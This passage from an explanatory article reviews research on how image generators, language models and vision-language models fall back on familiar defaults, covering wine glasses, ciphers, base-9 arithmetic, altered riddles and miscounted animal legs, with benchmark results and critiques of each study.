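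The cause is also unclear. Sports photographs may be more uniformly right-handed, but peeling fruit also occupies both hands, making it harder to tell which is doing the main work. The same AI model judged the pictures in both the search and the check, so any consistent error in how it judged hands would affect both.

None of this experiment's prompts asked for a left-handed person, so it measures Gemini 3.1 Flash Image's default, not how often the model would draw a left-handed person on request. Nobody appears to have published such a count for any 2026 image model, so the evidence that the default overrides instructions is still limited to the demonstrations from early 2025 and the forum reports. A right-handed default isn't enough to show an override, because a model with a strong default may still follow instructions, as Seedream 5 Pro did with the clocks.

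## Which other picture requests are pulled back to the common case?

Image models have returned wine glasses that aren't full, rabbits with two ears, and people sinking into a swimming pool when users asked for less ordinary versions. Photographs rarely show full wine glasses, for example. The evidence comes from pictures that users posted, a small set of prompts that one researcher has repeated since 2022, and a benchmark with more than 3,000 prompts.

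### A wine glass filled to the brim

Until spring 2025, ChatGPT users had great difficulty getting a picture of a completely full wine glass. In *Why can't ChatGPT*, the forum thread that also contains the failed left-handed guitarists, one user changed the prompt several times and then marked the empty part of the glass with ChatGPT's selection tool, but the wine still did not reach the rim. Liverpool Hope University's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, an expert comment from April 2025, attributes the half-filled glasses to the statistics of the training images. That is plausible, since photographers have little reason to fill a wine glass to the brim, but the comment gives no counts of training images.

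OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced a new image generator on 25 March 2025. Windows Central's *ChatGPT's new image generation tool is impressive* then reported that a Reddit user had got a glass filled to the brim. A participant in the forum thread suggested closing it because the new model had solved the problem. However, the Hacker News commenter jjbinx007 still couldn't get a full glass, even with follow-up requests. Another commenter succeeded with a much longer prompt, which asked for wine "almost at the point of spilling over".

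A restaurant's "full glass of wine" has plenty of room at the top, so a partly filled glass is an override only if the prompt excludes it, as "filled to the brim" does. In *Nano Banana 2*, a 2026 post about Google's image model of that name, a user asked for "a full glass of wine" and got roughly what a restaurant would serve, then wrote a stricter prompt that ruled out any gap below the rim. The successful pictures show that newer models can draw a glass filled to the brim, but not how often they do.

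### Rabbits with four ears and violins without a bridge

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has tried the same requests on successive OpenAI models. Davis (2022), in *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, gave DALL-E 2 ten descriptions of objects with unusual parts or materials, including a rabbit with four ears, an airplane with eagles' wings, and a violin with strings but no bridge (the piece of wood that holds the strings off the body). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had tried seven similar prompts a month earlier. Marcus and Davis (2024), in *Don’t Ride This Bike!*, recall that DALL-E 2 could almost never follow instructions about parts.

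For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2024), Davis tried all 17 prompts in November 2024 on ChatGPT, which by then used DALL-E 3. If a picture was wrong, he explained the mistake and asked again, up to three tries in all. The rabbit had two ears each time, and they grew larger with every correction. The three violin pictures were almost identical and all showed a bridge, even though ChatGPT correctly wrote in the accompanying text that without a bridge the strings would lie flat against the body. A bicycle "with no wheels" still had wheels after the first correction.

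Marcus and Davis counted 13 failures among these 17 prompts. Eight months later Davis reported 11 for the same session, which suggests that some pictures were borderline. By then he had repeated the prompts with GPT-4o's image generator, and only four of the 17 still failed after three tries (Davis 2025, under the same title). The four-eared rabbit and the violin without a bridge were correct on the first try. The airplane still had its ordinary wings as well as the eagle's, and the bicycle initially kept its front wheel.

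Only some of the failures look like frequency bias. When asked for a white bicycle with green wheels in 2024, ChatGPT made the seat and handlebars green too. Such bicycles are uncommon, so the colour had probably spread from the wheels to the other parts. The deer with two heads was correct on the first try in 2024, so unusual anatomy alone was not enough to cause a failure.

A default caused the trouble with the coffee cup with many holes. Davis never asked for coffee, and an empty cup would have been a good answer. In both years, ChatGPT drew coffee in the cup anyway and could not draw it behaving plausibly around the holes.

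Davis judged the pictures himself, and three tries in one conversation are not independent samples, because each new picture may build on the last. Still, the improvement between 2024 and 2025 is too large to dismiss. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists no later rerun, so there is no comparable result for the models of 2026.

### Pictures under altered laws

In June 2026, Lei and colleagues published a much larger test, CF-World, with 1,092 scenarios based on laws from middle-school physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote 3,000 candidates, and five of the researchers reviewed them and kept those that at least two approved.

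Each scenario has three prompts. The first asks for a scene under the ordinary laws of nature, such as a person wading in a swimming pool. The second changes a law and describes the visible result, such as a person walking on top of the water because its surface tension is infinitely strong. The third gives only the new law, so the model has to work out the result. In this example, most of the models that Lei and colleagues compared drew the ordinary scene correctly but still put the person in the water when the law changed.

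An AI judge scored each picture from 0 to 1 on its quality, the requested effect and whether the rest of the scene fitted the law. The requested effect counted most: with weights in the middle of the permitted ranges, a flawless picture that showed nothing of the altered law would score about 0.08. The reported scores are averages of partial credit, so 0.38 does not mean that 38% of the pictures were right.

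A counterfactual prompt deliberately contradicts the usual state of things. If a model's ordinary picture of a scenario scored below 0.5, both of its counterfactual scores for that scenario became zero. This prevents a model from getting credit for a strange picture when it can't draw the scene, but it also widens the gap between ordinary and counterfactual scores for weaker models.

Lei and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows eight of them, with Gemini-3-Pro as the judge:

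| Model | Ordinary law | Altered law, result stated | Altered law, result left to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

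Qwen-Image loses more than half of its score when the prompt describes an impossible result, while Nano Banana Pro loses less than a fifth. All four closed commercial models scored at least 0.65 when the prompt stated the result, and none of the ten open models reached 0.50. These scores are the relevant ones for overrides because, when the prompt gives only the altered law, a model can also fail by not working out the consequence. BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL that reasons before it draws, did better than BAGEL under the altered laws, but also on ordinary scenes.

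The other judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was stricter with the commercial models. With the result stated, it gave Nano Banana Pro 0.67 and Qwen-Image 0.35. The difference may be partly due to its instructions, since Lei and colleagues told it to look for flaws after it had given high scores to pictures that looked entirely ordinary. The two judges still ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order.

To check the judges against people, two members of the research team scored 1,000 pictures without knowing which model had made them. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two people reached 0.85 with each other. Against their average, Qwen3-VL-235B reached 0.76 and Gemini-3-Pro 0.71. Gemini-3-Pro agreed with them well on pictures from Nano Banana Pro (0.84) but less well on those from FLUX.2-dev (0.58),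 so its scores for open models may be less accurate. Such an error is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.76 and 0.38.

Lei and colleagues propose that a strong prior actively interferes with a model's ability to draw counterfactual scenes. They point out that Qwen-Image drew ordinary scenes better than FLUX.2-dev but counterfactual ones worse. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge, this result held over five repeated runs, with Qwen-Image averaging 0.837 on ordinary scenes and FLUX.2-dev 0.815. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, FLUX.2-dev was better at both. Across all 14 models, those that drew ordinary scenes well also tended to draw counterfactual ones well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better knowledge of the ordinary world is a handicap.

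### Three experiments on the cause

A model might fail on CF-World because it cannot apply a rule, because it cannot combine things that seldom appear together, or because naming an object leads it to draw the object as it usually looks. Lei and colleagues tested each possibility in a separate experiment. They used only the ten open models, with Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge.

**Symbolic rules.** This experiment used simple abstract elements instead of realistic scenes, so that drawing skill would matter less. Its 198 prompts covered 33 rules in ordinary and altered versions. Gravity, for example, could point left, right or up.

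**Rare pairs.** The researchers drew on an earlier dataset for 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, and Gemini-3-Pro supplied a common counterpart for each. Here the models only had to draw two things in the right relation, without applying a law.

In a renaming experiment, Lei and colleagues reused the CF-World prompts that state the result, but replaced the name of the main object or attribute with a description. They left the altered law unchanged. The wine glass, for example, would become something like "a clear bowl on a thin stem".

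The table gives the scores before and after each change for six models, with the average of all ten in the last row.

| Model | Symbolic rules: ordinary, altered | Pairs: common, rare | Result stated: named, described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-image | 0.61, 0.53 | 0.98, 0.89 | 0.38, 0.43 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.53, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.42, 0.51 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.97, 0.86 | 0.35, 0.37 |
| Show-o2 | 0.39, 0.37 | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.31, 0.37 |
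| BAGEL | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.98, 0.83 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.19, 0.07 | 0.97, 0.83 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| Average of ten | 0.38, 0.33 | 0.97, 0.85 | 0.35, 0.38 |

The symbolic scores are the hardest to explain by frequency. Most models already did badly when gravity pointed down. Changing the rule lowered their scores by only 0.05 on average, and Qwen-Image's score didn't drop at all. A model that scores 0.40 under both the ordinary and the altered rule has a general problem with following rules, which can explain its low score on the altered rule without a strong prior.

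Rare pairs are better evidence of frequency bias. The models drew common pairs almost perfectly, so they could evidently handle two objects and a relation between them, but every model did worse on unusual pairs. However, Lei and colleagues did not measure how often the pairs occur in any training set, and an unusual pair may also be harder to arrange in a picture, whatever its frequency.

Lei and colleagues conclude that rules are the main bottleneck, because scores for rare pairs stayed above 81% of their ordinary level while scores for altered rules fell to as little as 37%. Only Janus-Pro-7B fell that far. Averaged over the ten models, altered rules retained 87% of the ordinary score and rare pairs 88%, so the unusual versions lowered scores by about the same proportion in both experiments, and the difference between the experiments was in their ordinary scores.

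Replacing the object's name with a description raised the scores of all ten models, by between 0.01 and 0.09. That would be very unlikely if the change had no effect, but several of the gains are too small to interpret individually. SANA 1.5 gained 0.02, and its score varied by about that much when the researchers changed only the random starting noise. On average, renaming recovered 8% of the gap in scores between ordinary scenes and scenes where the prompt stated an impossible result. The extra detail in the description could have raised scores even if the object's name did no harm. Adding the same description while keeping the name would test this.

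The researchers go further and infer that diffusion models have a shallow attachment to particular words, whereas unified models have a deeper one that rewording cannot change. Their results provide little support for this. Show-o2, a unified model, gained more from renaming than three of the four diffusion models, and most of the apparent difference between the groups comes from FLUX.2-dev.

The common case could still exert a strong pull in CF-World itself. Abstract shapes may have no familiar appearance for a model to fall back on, whereas people in swimming pools do. Weak rule-following also cannot fully explain the low scores on prompts that state the result, because those prompts tell the model what to draw. But they are more complicated than the ordinary prompts, since they contain a law and its consequence as well as a scene. Frequency bias probably accounts for some of the 0.46 that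 the ten open models lose on average between the ordinary prompts and those that state the result. The scores don't show how much, because they don't distinguish a person standing in the water from a badly drawn person standing on it. Asking the ordinary scene's question about the counterfactual pictures as well would give a bias rate.

### Newer models on harder prompts

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested more recent models in October 2026 on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. One of its nine categories is counterfactual requests, such as a football team celebrating its loss after getting the lowest score. Under strict scoring, a picture must meet all of the prompt's hard requirements. Nano Banana Pro did so for 27.8% of the counterfactual prompts, Seedream 5.0 Pro for 24.1%, GPT-Image-2.5 for 23.0% and Qwen-Image for none. OpenAI's models have improved steadily in this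 category, starting from 7.0% for GPT-Image-1.

The prompts were selected to be hard, so low scores are expected, and the counterfactual ones were not the hardest. Nano Banana Pro passed 23.9% of all prompts and GPT-Image-2.5 passed 14.9%, both lower than their pass rates on counterfactual prompts. The categories differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but many of the other prompts ask for exact quantities or consistent physics without contradicting common sense, and the models failed those at least as often.

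Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a language model, write computer code that draws the picture. It passed 38.4% of the counterfactual prompts and 40.5% of all prompts. Its lead over Nano Banana Pro was smaller on the counterfactual prompts (10.6 percentage points) than on the whole benchmark (16.6). If habits learned from photographs were the main obstacle, drawing with code should have helped most on the counterfactual prompts.

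## Do language models do the same with text?

Language models also fall back on the common version when the instructions call for another one. Researchers can measure this more precisely in text than in pictures, because a task can have a single correct answer and they can predict which wrong answer a preference for common text would produce. They can also count how often a phrase or task appears in large collections of web text. Most of the detailed experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models have done better on some of them, but models tested in 2026 still often gave wrong answers to riddle-like questions.

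### A cipher that takes the same steps every time

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "clock" becomes "pybpx". Decoding a message means moving every letter back 13 places. The steps are the same for a line from a newspaper and for nonsense, so how common the message is should make no difference.

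GPT-4 decoded messages much more accurately when they were ordinary sentences than when they were unlikely strings of words. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 decode three sets of rot-13 messages. The first set contained 100 ordinary sentences from the news service Global Voices. For the second, another language model replaced some words with unlikely ones that still fitted the grammar. For the third, the researchers shuffled the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but 13% of the shuffled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

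Another of their tests shows overrides directly. The researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with an implausible word of similar spelling, then encoded the result. Both models produced the plausible word more often than the one in the message. GPT-4 decoded "bridge of their owl" as "bridge of their own", and "otters" as "others". McCoy and his co-authors point out that the same tendency is useful for correcting typing errors, but here the task was to decode the message as written.

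They explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is the prior of the decoded sentence. The factor before it measures how well the message fits that sentence. For a perfect decoder, only one sentence would fit, and the prior would have no effect. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some probability to sentences that almost fit.

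Suppose such a model gives the coded word a 90% chance if the original was "owl" and a 1% chance if it was "own". On that evidence alone, "owl" is ninety times as likely as "own". But if "own" is a thousand times more probable in the model at the end of that sentence, "own" becomes about eleven times as likely as "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim only that language models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

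The formula also predicts that when a model can barely do the task, its answer will depend mostly on the prior, because it gets little information from the message. GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and some of its answers were well-known sayings, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Inability and frequency bias can therefore contribute to the same error, since a model that cannot decode a message still has to produce something, and a very common sentence is a likely result.

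Frequency does not explain every error. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a rarer word that it had probably picked up from the instructions about ciphers.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

GPT-4 was also sensitive to how common the task was. In C4, a large collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which seems no harder than a shift of 3.

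McCoy and his co-authors found similar gaps in other tasks:

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy: common, rare |
|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of words | Join the second letters | 76%, 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33%, 0% |
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin (endings in "-ay") | The same with endings in "-uv" | 39%, 13% |
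| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80%, 32% |

Sorting provides a control because C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself, at least for numbers.

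GPT-4 made a counting error much like the 10:10 clock. It correctly counted 30 letters in one example, but also answered 30 when there were 29. Across lists of 1 to 100 items, how often the correct number appears in web text predicted accuracy better than the number's size did.

These counts make the link to frequency much firmer than it is for clocks, where nobody has counted the training pictures. But C4 is only a stand-in for OpenAI's training data, and its counts don't fully match GPT-4's performance. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3.

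In the main experiments, the researchers asked for an answer straight away, although step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy considerably. They chose this because they wanted to compare common and rare cases under equal conditions and did not claim that the rare ones were impossible.

### What changed with a reasoning model

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of their study on o1-preview, the version available in September 2024.

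Reasoning made o1-preview much better than GPT-4 at decoding the cipher, but no less dependent on how probable the answer was. It decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable content and 47% of those with the least probable, both far above GPT-4's rates. The gap between the two was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

The gap between common and rare tasks shrank, and on the original tests it almost disappeared. In the acronym task, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Because scores near 100% can hide a difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the coded messages had less probable content, it did better with a shift of 13 than with one of 12.

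It also used far more hidden reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it was equally accurate on both. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the rare version was still harder for the model. But for three of the five pairs of tasks, it used almost the same amount of reasoning for both versions.

No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview and may well decode all of these messages. A perfect score on the old tests would not prove that the bias is gone, as the harder sorting lists show.

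### Addition in base 9 and a retuned guitar

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models had learned general procedures or only their usual forms. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 11 tasks, each under its familiar rule and at least one changed rule. For example, one changed rule was to add in base 9, where one carries at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 27 is 63 instead of 62.

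A model could fail such a test because it ignored the new rule or did not understand it. For each task the researchers therefore added an easier question whose answer depends on which rule applies. In arithmetic, the model had to name the number that follows a given one. These are GPT-4's results for two-digit addition:

| Base | Next number (the check) | Sums, answered directly | Sums, step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples |
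|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9, but it got fewer than a quarter of the sums right when it answered directly. Misunderstanding how base 9 works can explain only a small part of its errors.

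GPT-4's results fit how often each base is used better than how difficult the sums are. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, while hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Sums in base 9 could be harder because they require more carrying, but base 8 requires even more, and GPT-4 did much better in it.

Unusual bases may also be harder if the model works through base 10. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition down into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the sum back. A model that works this way has two extra chances to make a mistake. In Wu and colleagues' melody task, a model may similarly recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it. They argue that relying on such an indirect method could itself be a sign that the model depends on the familiar form.

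GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when it was given 16 worked examples. Wu and his co-authors stress the gap that remained, but the improvement is just as informative. It shows that GPT-4 could do most of these sums, yet got most of them wrong when it had only the rule. However, the accuracy figures don't separate answers that would be right in base 10 from carrying mistakes, so they are weaker evidence of a default overriding an instruction than "owl" turning into "own".

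In the guitar task, a model had to give the fret at which a player presses each string to form a chord. In drop-D tuning, a common variation, the player lowers the lowest string from E to D, so every note on that string moves up two frets and a G moves from the third fret to the fifth. Answering directly, GPT-4 got 47.5% of the chords right in standard tuning and 22.5% in drop-D. When the researchers retuned two strings by three semitones each, it got 1.7%. As a check, they also asked for the first three notes on each string, and GPT-4 was right at least 83% of the time in every tuning.

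Wu and colleagues point out that, of the altered tunings, GPT-4 did best in drop-D, which is consistent with drop-D being the most common. But with step-by-step prompting, on which they base most of their analysis, it got only two more chords right in drop-D than in the next-best tuning (31 versus 29 out of 120). Accuracy also tended to fall as tunings got further from standard, so the amount of adjustment probably matters as well as frequency.

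Their chess result is starker. The researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether four-move openings were legal. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 correctly answered every question testing whether it knew the new positions, but its accuracy on the openings dropped from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

Still, models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too. Wu and his co-authors conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

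No one seems to have rerun these tests on current reasoning models either. The closest recent work is *The Illusion of What If* (2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about the consequences of a changed premise. All six were far from perfect. But models can make mistakes in a long chain of consequences for many reasons other than favoring the common case, so we can't tell from this result whether GPT-5.5 still has trouble with base 9.

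### Famous quotations with a different ending

The memo trap is the closest equivalent in text to requesting a clock at 2:35. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu submitted it to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. In one example from *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the prompt is an instruction to write a quote ending in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "heavy" and to the usual ending, "fonder", and count the more probable one as its answer.

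With only two options, every error means the model selected the familiar ending. The error rate is therefore also the bias rate, and an accuracy below 50% means the model selected the familiar ending more often than the requested one.

In most model families, accuracy on the 936 examples fell steadily as the models got larger. GPT-4 scored below 50%, lower than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned common phrases more firmly and so relies less on the prompt when a phrase conflicts with it.

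One weakness of the task is that a model might choose "fonder" as part of a longer sentence that ends in "heavy". McKenzie and his co-authors propose ruling this out by ending the options with a full stop. Their printed example already does this, so the objection can only apply to items that lack the full stop.

Two other tasks from the contest showed a similar pattern. In the first, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models corrected the mistake more often. Training models to follow instructions made them more likely to correct it in two families. In the second, the prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, and the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest.

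Larger models did not always do worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 prize tasks, accuracy fell as models grew, then recovered in the largest ones. On the memo trap task, however, Google's PaLM improved only slightly at its largest size and still scored below 50%.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested reasoning models on the same task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini became more accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude Sonnet 4 was less accurate with extended reasoning than without it, although reasoning for longer did not lower its accuracy further. Reasoning therefore does not always prevent the familiar ending. These results describe how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning and are more than a year old, so they leave open how often the models of late 2026 fall into the trap.

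### Riddles with the wrong familiar answer

In a well-known riddle, a father and his son are in a car crash. The father dies, and at the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him. He's my son." The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

Now suppose a prompt changes the riddle. A boy is hurt in a crash, and the surgeon, who is the boy's father, refuses to operate because the patient is his son. The model is asked how the surgeon is related to the boy, and it only has to repeat the prompt's statement that he is the father. "His mother" would be an override, because it correctly answers the famous riddle but contradicts this version. "His uncle" would also be wrong, but the famous riddle would not explain that error.

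*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) applies this idea to 25 well-known logic puzzles. The researchers wrote 149 altered versions that need the same kind of reasoning but have different details and solutions, and tested eleven language models. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often confidently gave the solution to the original puzzle, or used reasoning that no longer fitted.

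The comparison with people matters because a changed puzzle might be harder than the original. The models made some of their errors by elaborating too much rather than by repeating a remembered solution, so their overall error rate overstates the bias.

The most recent test, *The Riddle Riddle* (June 2026), compares genuine riddles, which need an inventive interpretation, with "riddle riddles", which have the same form but a plain, literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the literal ones. The default here is to look for a twist, rather than to give one particular answer such as "mother".

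The genuine riddles were probably in the training data and the literal ones were not, so the models may have remembered some answers to the genuine ones. That would widen the gap even if the models had no habit of looking for twists. But the researchers also recorded how the models reached their answers, and the models used the appropriate kind of reasoning less often on the literal questions. The riddle format can explain why a model looks for a trick in a plain question, which remembered answers to other riddles cannot easily do.

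## Do models that look at pictures also see the common case?

Vision-language models often report the usual version of a thing when the picture shows a different one, such as four legs on a dog that has five. This is frequency bias in the opposite direction, from picture to text. It also affects the evidence about image generators, because researchers use these models to score generated pictures, as Cazzaniga did with his clocks. If an image model correctly draws a rabbit with four ears and the scoring model reports two, the test will wrongly record that the default overrode the prompt.

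### A fourth stripe and a fifth leg

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They changed one element of a familiar subject, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma, and asked the models to count. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Earlier tests had often included the usual answer in the question, which made it hard to tell whether the picture or the wording had misled the model.

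The researchers made the pictures of animals and logos with image generators and the other pictures with code. The generators were also biased toward the common case. Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings on an Audi badge when asked for five, so people had to check every picture.

The term "bias rate" comes from this study, in which the researchers wrote down the predicted wrong answer to each question in advance. These are the averages for the five models:

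| Subject | Change | Correct answers | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Car and shoe logos | One graphic element changed | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and Chinese chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% | 93.45% |
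| Optical illusions | True answer reversed in half the pictures | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. This check left out the grids, which have no well-known version. The result shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count the parts, since they could have answered correctly by recalling the usual number.

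Some of the seven subjects are better evidence of frequency bias than others. Half of the illusion pictures were unaltered, and on the altered half the models averaged only 23.74%. Using that figure for the illusions would lower the overall average to about 13%. The grids don't measure frequency bias, because the researchers invented the patterns. A model that gives the number from the neighbouring cells is following the rest of the picture rather than its training data.

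Results from game boards are ambiguous for a different reason. A standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction. If a model is shown a board with 20 and cannot count them, it will probably guess 19, much as GPT-4 produced well-known sayings when it could not decode a cipher.

People show the same bias as models when they get only a glimpse of a picture. In a test with 78 people, those who saw an animal with an altered number of legs for two seconds gave the right number 93.75% of the time. Those who saw it for only 0.2 seconds were right half the time and gave the usual number in 34.44% of cases.

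Some much smaller models also counted the legs well. Moondream-2B, trained to mark the position of each thing it counts, was correct for 74.36% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B, also trained to point, reached 90.11% when it did so. The pictures therefore contain enough information for a model to count the legs, although this does not prove that o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro could do it.

### Do the models fail to see, or fail to look?

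Vo and colleagues looked inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Its vision encoder turns a picture into numbers, and its language model turns those numbers into an answer. A simple classifier using only the encoder's numbers could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

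The researchers conclude that the language model overrides the encoder's visual information. But if the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, as in the main test, the classifier may have detected traces of the editing instead of the leg. Rectangles drawn by code avoid this problem, and with them the classifier could tell four from five 99.42% of the time, while the complete model could do so 65.52% of the time. So LLaVA-OneVision loses some of the information even when the picture shows no animal with a familiar number of legs, though it does better than with the legs.

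Removing the background raised the five main models' average accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%, and lowered their bias rate to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the background prompts the usual answer. The models also seem to have trouble counting, because only about half of the usual answers that disappeared were replaced by correct ones, and other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27% of the total.

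o4-mini gave an even clearer sign of this. Before the question about legs, the researchers showed it two animals with the correct counts and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate dropped from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. o4-mini had mostly stopped answering "4" and still could not give the right number. The same treatment raised GPT-4.1 from 9.52% to 60.81%, so the usual answer had been hiding a usable ability to count in GPT-4.1 and very little of one in o4-mini.

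### What newer models do

Of two later models, GPT-5 scored 30.72% on the 2025 test, with a bias rate of 57.36%, and Grok-4 scored 17.71%. GPT-5's improvement was uneven. It got 84.72% of the questions about chess pieces right but only 4.76% of those about animal legs.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with more recent models. It uses 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary version and an altered one that differ only in the number of one part. The altered version might show a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. The numbers are mostly small so that difficulty with counting doesn't cause the errors. Each question offers four answers, including the true number and the usual one.

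Of the 16 models, 14 are open and two are commercial (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5). With reasoning switched off, the models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those scores are based on the majority answer of 25 people, which is likely to be more accurate than one person's.

The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers to altered pictures and another wrong number in 11.4%. The usual number therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected if a model chose at random among the three wrong options. The models gave the usual number about as often (39.3%) when they had to supply the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format does not explain the bias.

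A model's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, scored highest on altered pictures, at 64.6%.

The scores of 17.05% in 2025 and 49.5% in 2026 come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show how fast models improved. CounterCount uses different pictures, often changes the number by more than one, and offers four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. GPT-5's result on the original test is a better measure of improvement, but it dates from 2025. The newer figures may also understate what the strongest models can do, because CounterCount includes only two commercial models and its main test did not let them reason. In four open models, reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

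The effect of model size seems to have changed. In 2025, Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL models had a bias rate of 67.94%, against 52.56% for the smaller, and the larger of two Pixtral models was also more biased. They suggested that larger models are more biased because they have memorised more. In CounterCount, larger models within a family were more accurate and less biased, except in the Gemma-3 family. A larger model may have memorised the usual number better and also interpret the picture more accurately, so bias could rise or fall with size.

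### Missing parts and familiar shapes

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed parts, the bias rate was 64–67%, compared with 22–36% when they added parts. This may be partly because one leg of a dog often hides another in photographs, so a model that detects three legs and reports four will usually be right. The same answer is wrong when the picture clearly shows a dog with three legs.

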